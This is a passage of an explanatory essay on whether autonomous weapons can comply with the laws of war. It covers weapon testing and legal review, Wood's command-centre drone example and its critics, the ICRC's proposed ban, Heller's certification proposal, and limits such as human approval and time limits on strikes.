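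Engineers can fix the flaws that testers find, but every fix changes the model, so the 3,000 error-free trials of the old version do not establish the error rate of the new one.

States can also catch problems through a legal review. Additional Protocol I requires its members to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, reviewers must consider the weapon's normal or expected use, and must repeat the review if a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how it selects or strikes targets. Reviewers can restrict the weapon's use to the conditions in which it was tested, for example by prohibiting its use at night if testers tried it only in daylight. But they cannot work out how it would perform in untested conditions.

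The ICRC calls reviews essential but insufficient, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. It also doubts that statistics are enough. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing". A clean test record can help predict how often a weapon will fail, but not whom it will wrongly attack or why. Wood accepts some statistical uncertainty, as long as the weapon is predictable enough for the particular mission.

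### Does the law judge the weapon or the attack?

Wood argues that distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A weapon that makes mistakes may be unlawful to use in one place and lawful in another. He illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Besides soldiers, the building contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen people work in the office building next door. Wood assumes that the centre is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker has two options:

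- A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside and slightly endanger the people next door.
- A small autonomous drone with a gun would recognise combat dress with high reliability and weapons with medium reliability. It would kill every soldier, and also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone but not the bomb, since the law requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians. He considers the objection that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone selects them as targets. He replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre, which is a lawful target, and that the drone cannot break the law because it is not an agent and only executes a process. He adds that if failing to tell civilians from soldiers made a weapon unlawful, the bomb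 would be worse, because it cannot distinguish between them at all.

The example does show that a weapon with a high error rate can be the less harmful choice. The drone kills about half of the civilians in the building, a false positive rate of roughly 50%, while the bomb kills them all. But this depends on the bomb being the alternative. If the drone entered the office building by mistake and made errors at the same rate, it could kill 18 of 36 workers, most of whom the bomb would probably have spared.

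Wood's reply to the objection is less convincing. Suppose the commander sent soldiers instead, with orders to shoot anyone holding a long object, knowing that the cleaners carry mops. It would be hard to call the cleaners' deaths incidental, even though the soldiers' mission was to destroy the command centre. The drone follows a similar rule, which selects the same people whether or not the drone is an agent.

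The example also leaves out surrender. A bomb kills everyone at once, but a drone that moves from room to room gives soldiers time to drop their weapons and raise their hands. Wood still expects it to kill every soldier inside. Unless it can recognise surrender and wounds, it will probably attack people whom the law protects. Wood believes that machines can recognise clear surrenders, but he does not give this drone that ability.

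An attacker may have more than two options, such as using a drone with a human operator or attacking at night when the cleaners have gone home. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. The commander needs to know in advance that the autonomous drone will kill three to five civilians and not ten. That estimate would have to come from tests, and an enemy who knew the drone's weaknesses could make it wrong.

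### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC says an attack occurs each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a person or object, and that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. On this view, shooting a cleaner is an attack on a civilian, whatever the mission's purpose. It also breaks the ICRC's rule that every possible strike must be lawful when judged at activation.

Taken literally, that rule would require perfection, because any weapon with an error rate above zero could make an unlawful strike. The ICRC softens it somewhat by asking users to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. This softer standard is closer to Sparrow's standard of reasonable effort, but still much stricter than a comparison with a bomb. The weapon in the village example would clearly fail it, since its user could foresee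 about 20 attacks on protected people.

The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only under strict limits. The ICRC points out that states banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and that most states banned anti-personnel mines after weaker restrictions had failed to protect civilians. It also argues that a ban would work best if states agreed on it before such weapons existed, but the reported strikes near Bakhmut suggest that they may already exist.

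Heller opposes judging weapons by whether they are human. He thinks a ban could keep out machines that make fewer mistakes than soldiers. He prefers certification, in which people decide before a battle, away from the noise, fear and exhaustion of combat, whether a weapon can carry out a mission at least as well as human soldiers. This amounts to Sparrow's standard of actual performance. It works only if the certifiers have reliable error rates for both machines and soldiers in similar conditions, and at present they have neither.

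In November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

### Limits that make recognition easier

Armies could also restrict how they use these weapons, so that the software has less to recognise. The table compares four such limits. Others, such as requiring surrender beacons or attacking only people who are firing, have the drawbacks described earlier.

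| Limit | What becomes easier | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | The software no longer has the final say | The person sees only what the sensors record |
| No civilians in the area | The software need not tell fighters from civilians | Recognising wounded and surrendering soldiers |
| Only military equipment as targets | Tanks and radars are easier to classify than people | Noticing bystanders and crews who surrender |
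| A short time between launch and strike | A person can check the target just before launch | Changes in the last minutes or seconds |

Human approval could prevent many of the wrongful attacks in the village. The weapon would present 39 people to an operator, about 20 of them protected. If the operator catches 90% of the errors, about two protected people die. If the operator approves almost everything and catches only 10%, about 18 die. Heller cites research in which people trusted automated systems too much, even when they were experts, worked in teams or had been warned. Their trust grew as the systems became more accurate. People can also wrongly disregard a system. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people after disregarding their system's correct information that the plane was climbing.

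Sparrow adds that approval is impossible when the radio link fails or the fighting is too fast for people to decide well. Armies most want autonomy in those situations, and a weapon that always needs approval is no longer autonomous by the usual definition.

Keeping the weapon away from civilians removes the 980 villagers from the calculation, but not the fighters who stop being lawful targets. If a first strike incapacitates 8 of the 20 fighters, 40% of the people left in the area are protected. Civilians must also stay out of the area, which is easier to ensure at sea or behind a barrier than in a town. The ICRC would limit how long the weapon operates and how large an area it covers, and would require human supervision.

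Limiting targets to equipment helps most when the equipment is military by nature. A tank remains a military objective whoever is driving it, but a utility truck may carry soldiers or fleeing families. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous attacks on tanks, radars and warships but not on ordinary trucks. The software would still have to detect people nearby, as the deaths at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia show.

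Sparrow explains that tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the tank. A submarine's crew may surface, fly a white flag and come on deck. He thinks machines could plausibly learn to recognise these signals, which are larger and more standardised than an infantry soldier's gestures. Some engineers have proposed weapons that destroy only guns, for example by sawing through rifles with diamond-tipped blades. Sparrow doubts that this is practical, and notes that even a small strike on an artillery piece can kill its crew.

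A time limit leaves more of the recognition to the person who launches the weapon. Sparrow gives the example of a homing torpedo, which can take up to 40 minutes to reach a distant ship. If the ship surrenders in that time, he considers its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target at launch. A robot submarine that hunts for any military ship in a wide area is different. Suppose each enemy crew has a 1% chance of surrendering in any hour. The chance that a particular crew has surrendered is about 0.7% after 40 minutes but 38% after two days, though by then someone may have taken the crew prisoner and removed the ship.

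The commander who releases such a submarine has not seen the ships it will attack, and can only estimate how often it will strike one that has surrendered. A low estimate might satisfy someone who wants to reduce total wrongful deaths. But Sparrow argues that a low estimate may not be enough if the duty to take precautions is owed to each person whose life is at risk, because nobody will have checked whether that person's ship had surrendered.
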